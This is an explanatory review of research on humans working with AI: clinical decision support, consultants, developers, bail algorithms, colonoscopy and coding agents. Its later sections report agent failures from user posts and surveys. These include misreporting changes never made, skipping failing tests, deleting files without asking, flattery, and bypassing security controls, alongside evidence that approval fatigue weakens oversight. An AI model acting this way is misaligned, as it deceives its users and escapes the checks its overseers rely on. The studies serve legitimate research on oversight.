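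A second trial tested whether the tool affected patients' health. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), followed 9,691 patients of 103 Penda officers, who were again randomly assigned to work with or without the tool. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

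Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate favoured the AI (odds ratio 0.77), but the confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08. Agweyu and colleagues put the plausible range between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is still possible. The trial would also have missed benefits that take longer than two weeks to appear, as may happen when an infant's heart defect is found early.

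Expert reviewers again rated the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans as better, but found that officers made poor use of the tool. The reviewers considered 92% of 1,000 red alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%, and the reviewers thought 71.6% of the officers' responses weren't justified. Penda offered no extra incentives to use the tool during this trial, which may have weakened the tool's effect. Coaching might not have made patients healthier, though, since the earlier study included it and also found no clear effect on patients.

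Officers who had Penda's tool kept better records and made better decisions, at a cost of about 4 cents per patient. There is still no evidence that the tool improves health.

### Consultants and a task chosen to defeat GPT-4

A hospital can choose when its staff see an AI's advice, but an office that gives everyone a chatbot lets each person decide which tasks to use it for. Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested this kind of use in 2023 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. One group worked without AI, another had GPT-4, and a third had GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

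Business Data Solutions' *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026) reports the results. Some consultants worked on 18 small tasks that suited GPT-4, developing and marketing an imaginary product. Those with AI completed 12.2% more of the tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated about 40% better. The gain in quality was about 0.96 standard deviations, nearly twice the average gain over people working alone found in the 2026 meta-analysis.

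Other consultants got a business case that required them to combine a spreadsheet with interview notes. The researchers had designed the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants reached the right answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with AI.

The "jagged frontier" of the title is the uneven boundary between tasks that AI does well and tasks that it does badly. Two tasks can look equally hard to a consultant even though AI does one well and the other badly. The researchers chose the study's second task so that GPT-4 would do it badly. The loss of about 19 points therefore shows how much a bad match can lower performance, but it doesn't measure how often consultants would meet such a task in a normal week.

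The frontier has also moved a long way. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute (2026) notes that the study appeared in a journal only in March 2026, when GPT-4 was long out of date. Current AI agents can open a spreadsheet and compare it with interview notes, so they might find the task GPT-4 failed easy. But Epoch AI's tests showed that they still can't do some work. A firm can't use the 2023 results to decide which tasks to hand over today, but it should still expect people to be misled when they misjudge where the frontier is.

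### A person and an agent making advertisements

GPT-4 only answered the consultants' questions, but in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) studied an AI that could also do the work. They randomly paired 2,234 people recruited online with either another person or an agent built on GPT-4o, and gave them 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent could write in the shared document, choose or generate images and send messages, but only people could submit an ad.

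People with an AI partner submitted 50% more ads each than people with a human partner. But a human pair has two workers, and the published totals imply about 5.8 ads per human-AI team and 7.6 per human pair. The agent therefore contributed less than a second person did, although it might still be worth using because it costs so much less.

The experiment also had no group of people working alone. If one person could have made 5.8 ads in 40 minutes unaided, the agent did not increase the number of ads. Ju and Aral acknowledge this gap and point to other studies in which AI made individuals more productive.

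Raters scored the human-AI teams' text 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale and their images 0.14 points lower. These teams' ads were also more similar in wording. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where users saw them 4.9 million times. Ads from the two kinds of team performed about equally well. One extra point of text quality was associated with about 3.5% more clicks, so the human-AI teams' advantage in text would have meant only about 1% more clicks, a difference too small for the trial to detect.

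People paired with the agent sent 56% more messages than people in human pairs and made 73% fewer edits to the text themselves. They left 58% of the writing to their partner, compared with 50% in human pairs. Those who left more of the writing to the agent produced better text but not better images, and their ads were more uniform.

Human pairs that chatted in a friendly way tended to produce more ads, while human-AI teams that did so tended to produce worse ones. Human-AI teams that stuck to instructions and planning tended to do better. But Ju and Aral randomly assigned only the partner, not how people talked to it, so people who understood the task better may also have given clearer instructions. Telling staff to stop chatting with the AI might therefore have no effect.

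### Developers who were slower than they thought

In early 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, ran a trial in which experienced developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on software projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

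The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI than without it. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut the time by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%. With only 16 developers, the size of the slowdown is uncertain (2% to 39%).

Developers could choose whether to use AI on the tasks randomly assigned to allow it. Someone who used it only where it saved time couldn't have been slower on average, so the slowdown looks like a failure to choose the right tasks to delegate. Becker and colleagues considered 21 explanations and found evidence for five: developers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI's code was often unreliable, and the AI lacked background knowledge that nobody had written down. Developers accepted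 fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. As in the earlier calculations on checking, a tool that often fails can take more time than it saves.

Some developers also found the work less tiring with AI and may have been happy to give up some speed, but that wouldn't explain why they thought they were faster.

Missing feedback might explain it. The developers forecast fairly well how long each task would take, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. They find out how long each task took, so they have plenty of chances to learn. But they don't repeat the same task without AI, so they can't compare the two times.

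### Why METR couldn't repeat the trial

In August 2025, METR began a larger trial of newer tools with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (between 38% less and 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (between 15% less and 9% more). Both results could be due to chance, and METR considers them unreliable.

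The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

A trial can miss a benefit of AI if developers hold back the tasks it would speed up. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it cuts the total from 10 hours to 8. If the developer submits only those six tasks, the trial will show no time saving.

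The time developers spent on a task became harder to measure because they now worked on something else while an agent finished it. Developers did not complete some of the tasks they were supposed to do without AI, and one developer completed none of them.

METR thinks AI was probably speeding up developers by early 2026, but can't say by how much. The 19% slowdown in the first trial shouldn't be quoted as a fact about current tools. Developers' reluctance to work without AI doesn't prove that it makes them faster, because developers in the first trial also liked it, even though it slowed them down. Technical staff METR surveyed in May 2026 thought AI had made them about twice as valuable to their employers, according to TBS Graduates' *The rise of AI-dependent developers could create a bigger problem*. The first trial is a reason to be cautious about such estimates.

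METR is considering several other designs. Giving everyone fixed tasks would stop developers from withholding tasks, but they would no longer be working on their own. Assigning each developer to use AI for every task or none would also prevent withholding, but even more developers might refuse to join. Shorter and better-paid experiments might persuade more of them to take part.

### What the trials measured

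The trials tested different adoption decisions, and most compared the team with whatever the employer would otherwise have used.

| Trial | Team compared with | Speed or workload | Quality and errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography, Sweden | Two radiologists | 44% less reading | More cancers found, no more false alarms |
| Error alerts, first Kenyan study | Officer alone | Not a main result | Fewer errors in records |
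| Error alerts, second Kenyan trial | Officer alone | 11-minute visits in both groups | Better records, no clear change in treatment failure |
| Consultants | Consultant alone | 25% faster on suitable tasks | Better on suitable tasks, worse on one chosen to defeat the AI |
| Advertisements | Two people | 50% more ads per person | Better text, worse images, similar clicks |
| Software, early 2025 | Developer alone | 19% slower | Similar code quality |
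| Software, from August 2025 | Developer alone | Too biased to say | Not a main result |

Measurements of speed can overstate the benefit of AI if they leave out extra work done by other people. METR counted the time developers spent revising their code after a colleague's review, but not the colleague's own time. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming, reports company data in which review time rose much faster than developers' output.

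Users' opinions did not reliably show whether a tool worked. All 36 Kenyan officers with AI Consult who answered a survey said it had improved their care, and ratings of their records also showed an improvement. But METR's developers were similarly positive about a tool that slowed them down.

Several laboratory findings also appear in the field trials. The consultants did worse when GPT-4 was wrong, as did the doctors in the vignette trials who read faulty recommendations. Penda's officers often ignored good alerts, like the clinicians who kept their wrong answers when the AI was right. The Swedish trial fits the finding that software can be good at deciding which cases need a person.

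Other findings don't carry over so well. In one experiment that Becker and colleagues cite, programmers built a simple web server 56% faster with AI, but the task was short and self-contained, unlike work on a million lines of existing code. Radiologists gave many wrong ratings in Dratsch's unusually severe test, but false alarms didn't increase in the Swedish trial.

The Kenyan study also suggests that officers may have learned from the alerts. Among officers who saw them, the share of visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35%, while it hardly changed among the others. Korom and colleagues conclude that officers learned to avoid common mistakes, though some may only have learned to write notes that avoided a red result. Still, the officers had to make each decision before the AI commented on it, unlike the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study who let the AI write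 their code and learned little.

The average laboratory team did worse than its better member working alone. None of these trials included the AI working alone, so they can't confirm or refute that result. Becker and colleagues found early signs that agents could often write the core of a solution by themselves but left out tests and documentation.

Penda's hidden alerts suggest a safe way to test an AI alone. The software recorded the alerts it would have shown half the officers, without affecting any patient. A clinic could record an AI's full diagnosis and treatment plan in the same way, and have independent doctors rate it alongside the officer's own. That would cost little more than the ratings Penda's researchers already paid for, but it couldn't show how patients would have fared under the AI's plan.

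## Records from systems in daily use

Courts, hospitals and software companies keep records of far more decisions than any experiment could cover, but these records usually show only the outcome of the decision someone made. For example, a court finds out whether a defendant would come back for trial only if the judge releases the defendant.

This selection problem can make it impossible to tell whether people improve on an AI's advice. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and an algorithm would also have released 80, including 70 of the same people. Of the judge's 80, 12 miss a court date or are arrested again, a misconduct rate of 15%. Nine of those 12 are among the 70 whom the algorithm would also have released. The judge detained the other 10 people the algorithm would have released, so the court's records don't show how many of them would have missed a court date or been arrested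 again. The algorithm's misconduct rate could therefore be anywhere from 11% (9 in 80), if none of them would have, to 24% (19 in 80), if all of them would have.

### Judges who overrule a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020 in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. A program scored each defendant's risk of a new arrest from 1 to 6 and recommended detaining those who scored 6, about 16% of the total. Judges could overrule it for any reason, and did so in 18% of cases.

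The court assigned judges by shift, so judges working at similar times got similar defendants by chance. Angelova and colleagues could therefore estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Suppose one judge releases 80% of the defendants with low scores, and 12% of those released commit misconduct. A more lenient judge releases 90%, and 14% of those released commit misconduct. Continuing the line suggests about 16% for a judge who released them all. Angelova and colleagues repeated this for many score cut-offs to estimate the algorithm's likely results at each judge's own release rate. They matched the release rate because a judge who detains more people will usually see less misconduct, even if the judge chooses poorly whom to detain.

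Random assignment made it possible to estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Without it, the records could only have placed that share between 0% and 98%, depending on whether one assumes the best or the worst about every detained defendant. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm, and nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

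The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They had about as much experience as their colleagues and overruled the program about as often for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have done better because of how they used information that the program ignored. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

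A court could in principle let only the better judges overrule the program, but identifying them takes a lot of data. Angelova and colleagues had about 610 randomly assigned cases per judge, and few insurers could match that for each claims handler.

Overrides also depend on what a judge stands to lose. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions in borderline cases by 30–40%, apparently because it made judges less liable for a mistake. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, but misconduct barely changed. More agreement with an algorithm is therefore poor evidence that people are using it better.

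### Child-welfare staff and a faulty score

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports a result more favourable to human judgement, based on a computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers on the county's hotline for child abuse and neglect decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a program that uses public records to score the risk to the children from 1 to 20. The program labels the riskiest cases "mandatory", and workers need a supervisor's approval not to investigate them.

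Some of the program's database queries wrongly returned zeros, so some of the scores it showed were too low or too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the correct scores. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers chose to investigate almost 60% of the calls whose score was too low, but only about 30% of the rest. They seem to have chosen well, since social workers offered services to more than half of the families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

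Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the calls wrongly labelled "mandatory", only somewhat lower than the 66% they investigated among all calls with that label.

They could correct the scores because they had information that the program lacked or had misread:

- They had the details of the call itself, which the score didn't use.
- They could look up the family in the county's data system, which held the correct records even when the program was reading zeros. A worker could see a family's earlier child-welfare cases when the program had counted none.
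- They had learned to make these decisions before the program existed, so they knew how to interpret the raw records.

The last advantage may not persist. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the program arrived would do as well. Bainbridge had the same worry about lost practice in industrial plants.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things. The bail study tested whether judges predict better than a working algorithm, while the hotline study tested whether staff can compensate for a faulty one. In Allegheny County, a score counted as "wrong" if it differed from what the program should have shown. A worker who always reproduced the program's correct score would look perfect by this measure but would add nothing once the county fixed the fault.

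The judges also had less information, since they usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which typically lasted under five minutes. The selection problem remains at the hotline. If staff decided against an investigation, nobody visited the family, so the records can't show how many at-risk children the staff missed.

The workers made up for the fault in individual cases, but this didn't fix the program. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that showing them the program's inputs might have helped them find the fault. It might also have discouraged them from opening the original records, and they would then have missed more of the wrong scores.

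### Colonoscopy without the AI

Hospital records can also show how people perform when the AI is off. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that began using an AI in late 2021 to mark possible polyps on the doctor's screen. After that, the date determined whether the AI was on or off. The researchers compared only examinations done without the AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

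The share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). This was a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and a drop remained after statistical adjustment for the patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

No comparable clinics continued without AI, so anything else that changed over those six months could explain the difference. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists longer-term trends, the season and a different mix of patients as possible causes. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which tends to lower the rate, but more of them were men, which tends to raise it. The reason for the examination was missing from the records of over a third of all patients.

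Chance may also have exaggerated the drop, since a clinic with an unusually high rate in autumn would tend to fall back in winter with or without AI. This could explain why, as the researchers say in The Hospitalist, the drop was larger at clinics that started with higher rates. They take the pattern as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are affected.

Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost skill. They were still using the AI on other days and may have searched less carefully when it was off. The study also did not find a change in the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after), though these are too rare for the study to rule out a change.

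Pedersen, Mori and colleagues found no such loss in a Norwegian trial published in June 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

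| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. After adjustment for differences between patients, their later detection rate was almost the same as at the start, so the unadjusted rate of 36.3% is weak evidence of learning. Three of these seven doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

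The experienced doctors are the better comparison with those in Poland. The AI didn't noticeably help them, so they may never have depended on it. The confidence interval also includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so a modest decline would fit both studies. Like the Polish study, the Norwegian trial had no group that worked without AI throughout, and each doctor typically did only 100 to 300 examinations with it. Neither study can show what happens after ten years.

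### How people supervise coding agents

Records from AI agents can show how closely people supervise the work, because the software can log each request for permission. In early 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for permission before every action unless the user changed the settings. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

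Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

That may be right, but the records would look similar if people were paying less attention. Users who approve each step can refuse a bad one, so they have little need to interrupt. Interruptions could therefore rise just because people had stopped approving individual steps. People who found the agent unreliable may also have given up long before their 750th session, leaving the more trusting users in the data. Nobody knows whether experienced users were watching during the 91% of turns they didn't interrupt.

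Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined who decides what in about 400,000 sessions. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. The agent took about ten actions per instruction. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

This suggests that knowing the subject helps people rescue a failing task. But Claude rated both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript, so a successful session may have made the user look more expert. Anthropic also couldn't tell whether anyone went on to use the code.

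### How alert fatigue develops

People who see many warnings that require no action start to pay less attention to all warnings, which is called alert fatigue. Approval fatigue is the same problem with requests for permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests.

The systems described so far had very different refusal rates, but the rates alone don't prove fatigue where they were low or good judgement where they were high.

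| Who decided | What the system recommended or asked for | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Bail judges | Release the defendant | 12% |
| Bail judges | Detain the defendant | 54% |
| Call workers | Investigate a "mandatory" case | 34% |
| Claude Code users | Permission for one action | 3% |
| Claude Code users | Approval of a plan | 39% |

Most of the judges made things worse by refusing, but some of the call workers' refusals corrected a computer fault. Penda's officers in Kenya rarely followed red alerts in full, though most of the alerts were sound. A 3% refusal rate would be fine if users refused exactly the agent's unsafe actions. Detecting fatigue therefore requires knowing which warnings deserved attention.

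Anthropic tested human review by paying 1,053 people to work with the agent and replacing one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier requests. Testers who approved requests quickly may have been more likely to reach 50, so part of this drop could reflect differences between testers rather than a change in their behaviour. Testers also had less reason to be careful because they were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Anthropic had an interest in human review looking poor, since it published these figures in August 2026 to justify replacing most permission requests with an automatic check by default on several plans.

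Still, it's easy to see how such a habit could form. Suppose a programmer gets 100 requests a day and one in 500 is dangerous, or one every five working days. A programmer who catches 17% of them will read about 2,900 requests for each one caught. At 5%, that rises to 10,000, or 20 weeks of work. Careful reading rarely catches anything, and it catches less as attention fades. If a missed command does no visible harm, the programmer also never learns that it was dangerous.

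Time pressure adds to this. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview participant said they often approved requests without much thought when "in a rush to deliver something or to finish something".

Users probably reject plans more often than single actions because plans are rarer and easier to judge, though many of those rejections may mean only that the user wanted something else. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) recommends a form of the decision design described earlier, in which low-risk actions go ahead, risky ones need approval and some are forbidden altogether. That could remove most approval requests, since only 0.8% of actions in Anthropic's February data on its customers' agents appeared irreversible, though Claude classified the actions.

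### What users say went wrong

Approval records can't show whether an agent then did the job as its user wanted. Mittal and colleagues used a language model to look for delegation failures in 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They define a delegation failure as an agent carrying out a task in a way its user didn't expect, and they excluded cases where the agent wasn't capable of the task. The model found 6,623 instances, which fall into 23 categories and seven groups.

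| Group | Share of instances | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | Keeps running without getting anywhere |
| Following instructions and plans | 26.8% | Departs from a plan the user approved |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reports changing a file that it never changed |
| Limits of authority | 15.7% | Deletes something without asking |
| Social norms | 6.8% | Agrees with the user against the evidence |
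| Exposure of information | 2.5% | Reveals customers' names |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | Skips failing tests so that the rest pass |

The largest categories were running without making progress (15.4%), ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%), departing from the expected course of action (11.5%), misreporting what the agent had done (10.3%) and using far more resources than the task needed (9.1%).

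Over the 18 months, the share of reported failures involving instructions and plans fell from 31% to 21%, while the share involving stopping and resources rose by an average of 0.6 percentage points a month. Mittal and colleagues suggest that agents got better at following instructions, so people gave them longer tasks, which leave more room for waste. But when one kind of failure becomes rarer, the others make up more of the total even if they happen no more often.

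The posts can't show how common each failure is. People tend to post about unusual or infuriating events, Reddit users may not resemble other users, and these communities lean towards coding. The language model also missed about a third of the failures in a sample that people had checked, though it was nearly always right about those it reported.

Mittal and colleagues then tested how misleading the posts were by surveying 73 experienced users of AI agents. When first asked to recall a failure, only 36 described a specific one, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. Each participant then read short descriptions of five kinds of failure and said whether they had experienced them. This time, every category was recognised by at least one participant. For instance, 13 of the 16 people asked about agents that flattered them or apologised too much had met one, yet nobody had mentioned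 this unprompted.

How often a category of problem appeared in the Reddit posts had almost no relation to how many participants had experienced it (a correlation of 0.03). An employer who ranked problems by number of complaints would probably get the order wrong. There is a well-established field of research on information leaks, which only 1 of 14 participants had experienced, but hardly any research on agents that keep running without making progress, which 11 of 17 had experienced.

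Participants also rated how severe each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. They expected more severe failures to be harder to notice (the correlation between severity and ease of noticing was −0.61). They rated an agent bypassing a security control as most severe, at 4.2 out of 5. Agents taking drastic steps without asking, or misreporting their work, were also among the severe failures that participants expected to miss.

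These ratings are opinions from only 14 to 17 people per category, and nobody tested whether the raters would notice the failures. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less severe and generally easier to spot than did people who had only read about it. Some of the correlation may therefore arise because unfamiliar failures seem both more severe and harder to spot.

The survey also has a selection problem, because people can report only the failures they notice. Someone who didn't notice their agent disabling a security check would honestly answer that this had never happened to them. The failures that are hardest to notice may therefore be more common than the survey suggests. A log of the agent's actions could reveal some of them, but *From Delegation to Action Approval* found that only 20% of developers logged or audited what their agents did.

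## Surveys and workplace studies of AI adoption

Managers usually decide whether anyone logs what an AI agent does and whether anyone gets time to read the log. They also decide how fast to introduce AI, whether to set targets for its use, how many staff to keep, how much training to give and who answers for errors. Researchers can seldom assign these decisions at random, so most of the evidence comes from asking executives and workers about them. This evidence is weaker than evidence from field trials, and there is almost none on early staff cuts.

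### What executives report

In surveys from late 2025, the share of US firms using AI ranged from 18% to 78%, according to a Federal Reserve comparison (2026). The lower figure weights all firms equally, while the higher one, from a different survey, gives more weight to firms with more employees. For example, if only the 10 largest of 100 firms use AI but they employ 80% of the workers, the first method gives 10% and the second gives 80%.

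Weighting explains only part of the gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which uses the Census Bureau survey behind the 18%, gets 32% when it weights firms by employment. Among firms that use AI, 57% use it in three or fewer business functions, such as sales. Economists quoted in Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026) call this "wide but shallow".

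For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of their firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The average productivity gain was about 0.29%, according to Business Standard's *AI's productivity promise remains elusive for 90% executives, study finds*. The executives expected another 1.4% over the next three years.

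These figures are executives' estimates rather than measurements from company accounts, and the executives used AI for only about 1.5 hours a week. Workers who use AI are more positive, with 56% saying they completed more work in a European Central Bank survey from June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Euro Area AI Users Report Completing More Work as Reviews Limit Gains* (2026). Both groups could be right, because finishing a report sooner doesn't raise the firm's output if a colleague then takes longer to check it.

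### The productivity J-curve

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, asked nearly 750 US finance chiefs about productivity in two ways. Asked directly, they said AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% on average in 2025. They also estimated how much AI had changed their firm's revenue and staff numbers, and those answers implied a gain of only 0.6%. For 2026 they expected 3.0% by the first measure and 1.8% by the second.

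Baslandze and colleagues think the gap probably reflects a delay, because the implied gain for 2026 matches the reported gain for 2025. But the 2026 figure is a forecast by the same people who reported the 2025 gain. They may overestimate what AI does, as the developers in METR's study did when AI slowed them down.

Economists including Kristina McElheran and Erik Brynjolfsson have argued that when a firm adopts a new technology, its productivity follows a J-curve, falling before it rises. The firm has to retrain people and reorganise their work, which costs money but produces nothing to sell. Suppose an office of ten claims handlers processes 1,000 claims a month. In the first year with AI, two of them spend their time training colleagues and rewriting procedures, while the other eight process 110 claims each. The office handles 880 claims a month, 12% fewer than before. Once all ten are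 back on claims and processing 130 each, it handles 1,300.

A manager can't treat a fall in output in the first year as evidence that a rise will follow, because useless software would also reduce output. The finance chiefs' answers don't show a widespread fall either, since they imply that AI lowered productivity in 2025 at no more than about one firm in ten. This is only weak evidence against the J-curve, because a finance chief may not blame AI for hours lost to retraining.

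Firms seem to know how much they use AI. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using it six months later, and about 21% were, according to TechInformed's account of research by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. But early adopters' reasons for using AI didn't consistently match what later happened in their industries. Surveys are therefore better evidence of what firms do with AI than of what they gain from it.

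### Why failure rates are weak evidence

The most widely quoted failure rate comes from a 2025 MIT Media Lab report, which claimed that 95% of organisations were getting no return on AI. According to Gizmodo, the report drew on 150 interviews with executives, a survey of 350 employees and 300 publicly known AI deployments. Companies choose which deployments to publicise, so those 300 may not be representative.

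The claim also depends on what counts as a failure. Gizmodo describes the result both as the share of organisations that saw no return and as the share of pilot projects that didn't raise revenue. A company that tries ten cheap pilots and keeps one has a 90% failure rate by the second measure, but may have made a good investment. A project that saves staff time without raising revenue, as Sweden's breast-screening system might, could also count as a failure. If the J-curve argument is right, even successful projects will look like failures when researchers measure them early.

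Other figures have even weaker support. UNSW BusinessThink's *Why AI systems fail without human-machine collaboration* gives IBM's Watson an 80% failure rate in healthcare without naming a source. These rates also don't show what caused the failures. Fortune (2025) notes that the MIT report attributed the failures to a "learning gap" in organisations rather than to the technology, but a high failure rate would fit either explanation.

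### Targets for AI use

Targets for AI use can encourage people to use AI where it doesn't help. The best-known evidence is a 2025 survey on "workslop", AI-generated work that looks polished but leaves the recipient to do the thinking. The company BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 US desk workers. According to BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions*, 40% of respondents had received workslop in the previous month, and each incident took about two hours to resolve.

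BetterUp estimates that workslop costs $186 a month per employee, or $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people. These figures agree only if the $186 applies to the 40% who received workslop, since $186 × 12 × 4,000 is about $8.9 million. Applying it to all 10,000 employees would give about $22 million.

BetterUp sells a staff development platform that it promotes as a solution to this problem, so it benefits if employers take the problem seriously. The survey also relied on recipients to judge whether AI had produced the work and whether it was poor. Without a comparable figure for bad reports and slides from before AI, nobody can tell how much of the burden is new.

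Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock (2026), in *Why People Create AI “Workslop”—and How to Stop It*, used the same survey to study the people who send workslop. Robichaux is BetterUp's chief executive. Of the respondents, 53% admitted sending colleagues AI-generated work that was unhelpful or low in effort or quality. The main reason people gave was being stretched too thin. Leaders had encouraged 41% of respondents to use AI without giving detailed instructions, and one vice president complained of a "huge mandate" that never specified what good output looked like.

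Niederhoffer and colleagues conclude that vague mandates and overwork cause workslop. Respondents' explanations support the claim about overwork, though people may find it easier to blame their workload than to admit carelessness. The evidence on mandates is weaker because the article doesn't compare firms that set targets with similar firms that didn't. People who felt competent with AI and in control of it were half as likely to produce workslop, but they may have been more careful workers to begin with.

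### Time for checking and early staff cuts

Workers estimated that they spent 6.4 hours a week making AI usable, which Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) call "botsitting" in *The Work AI Index 2026*. Their survey covered 6,000 full-time workers in the United States, Britain and Australia who do most of their work on a computer. The 6.4 hours consisted of 2.3 hours giving AI background information, 2.2 hours checking its output, 1.7 hours fixing problems and 0.2 hours on other tasks such as cleaning up after colleagues.

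Hinds works for Glean, which sells a workplace AI platform, and the report attributes much of this work to disconnected tools and missing information about the company. The sample also leans towards the technology industry and heavy AI users. But the European survey gives some independent support. According to EconoTimes, workers whose output hadn't risen most often blamed the extra time that reviewing took.

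Some of the 6.4 hours is useful work. People who reported that AI improved both their productivity and the quality of their work spent 40% of their AI time on botsitting, compared with 33% for those who benefited least. Managers who try to reduce these hours could therefore cut useful checks.

The report counts 69% of AI users as handing in work they haven't checked, don't understand or couldn't defend, but that figure includes people who use unapproved tools, some of whom may check everything carefully. Two narrower answers are more informative: 41% say they sometimes deliver AI-generated work they couldn't explain, and 12% say they knowingly deliver output they believe is wrong.

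Having time to check AI's work matters most when an employer cuts jobs before it knows how much work AI saves. Workers in the survey said AI saved them about 11 hours a week and automated 27% of their output. Since 27% of a 40-hour week is 10.8 hours, the 11 hours may not subtract the time they spent supervising AI.

Suppose that is right, and ten claims handlers each hand over 11 hours of work a week to AI but spend 6.4 hours supervising it. The office saves 46 hours a week, slightly more than one full-time job. A manager who saw only the 11 hours would count 110 hours saved and might cut two jobs. The other eight handlers would have 354 hours of work and 320 hours to do it in. They would probably skimp on checking first, because nobody notices a skipped check until an error turns up.

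The surveys show that many employers expect to cut jobs, but they don't measure what happens to teams after the cuts. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, though most had seen no effect yet. Baslandze and colleagues found that large firms expected the same reduction in 2026 alone. Some companies have reversed such cuts, but a few cases aren't enough to estimate how often early cuts go wrong.

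### Who answers for an AI employee

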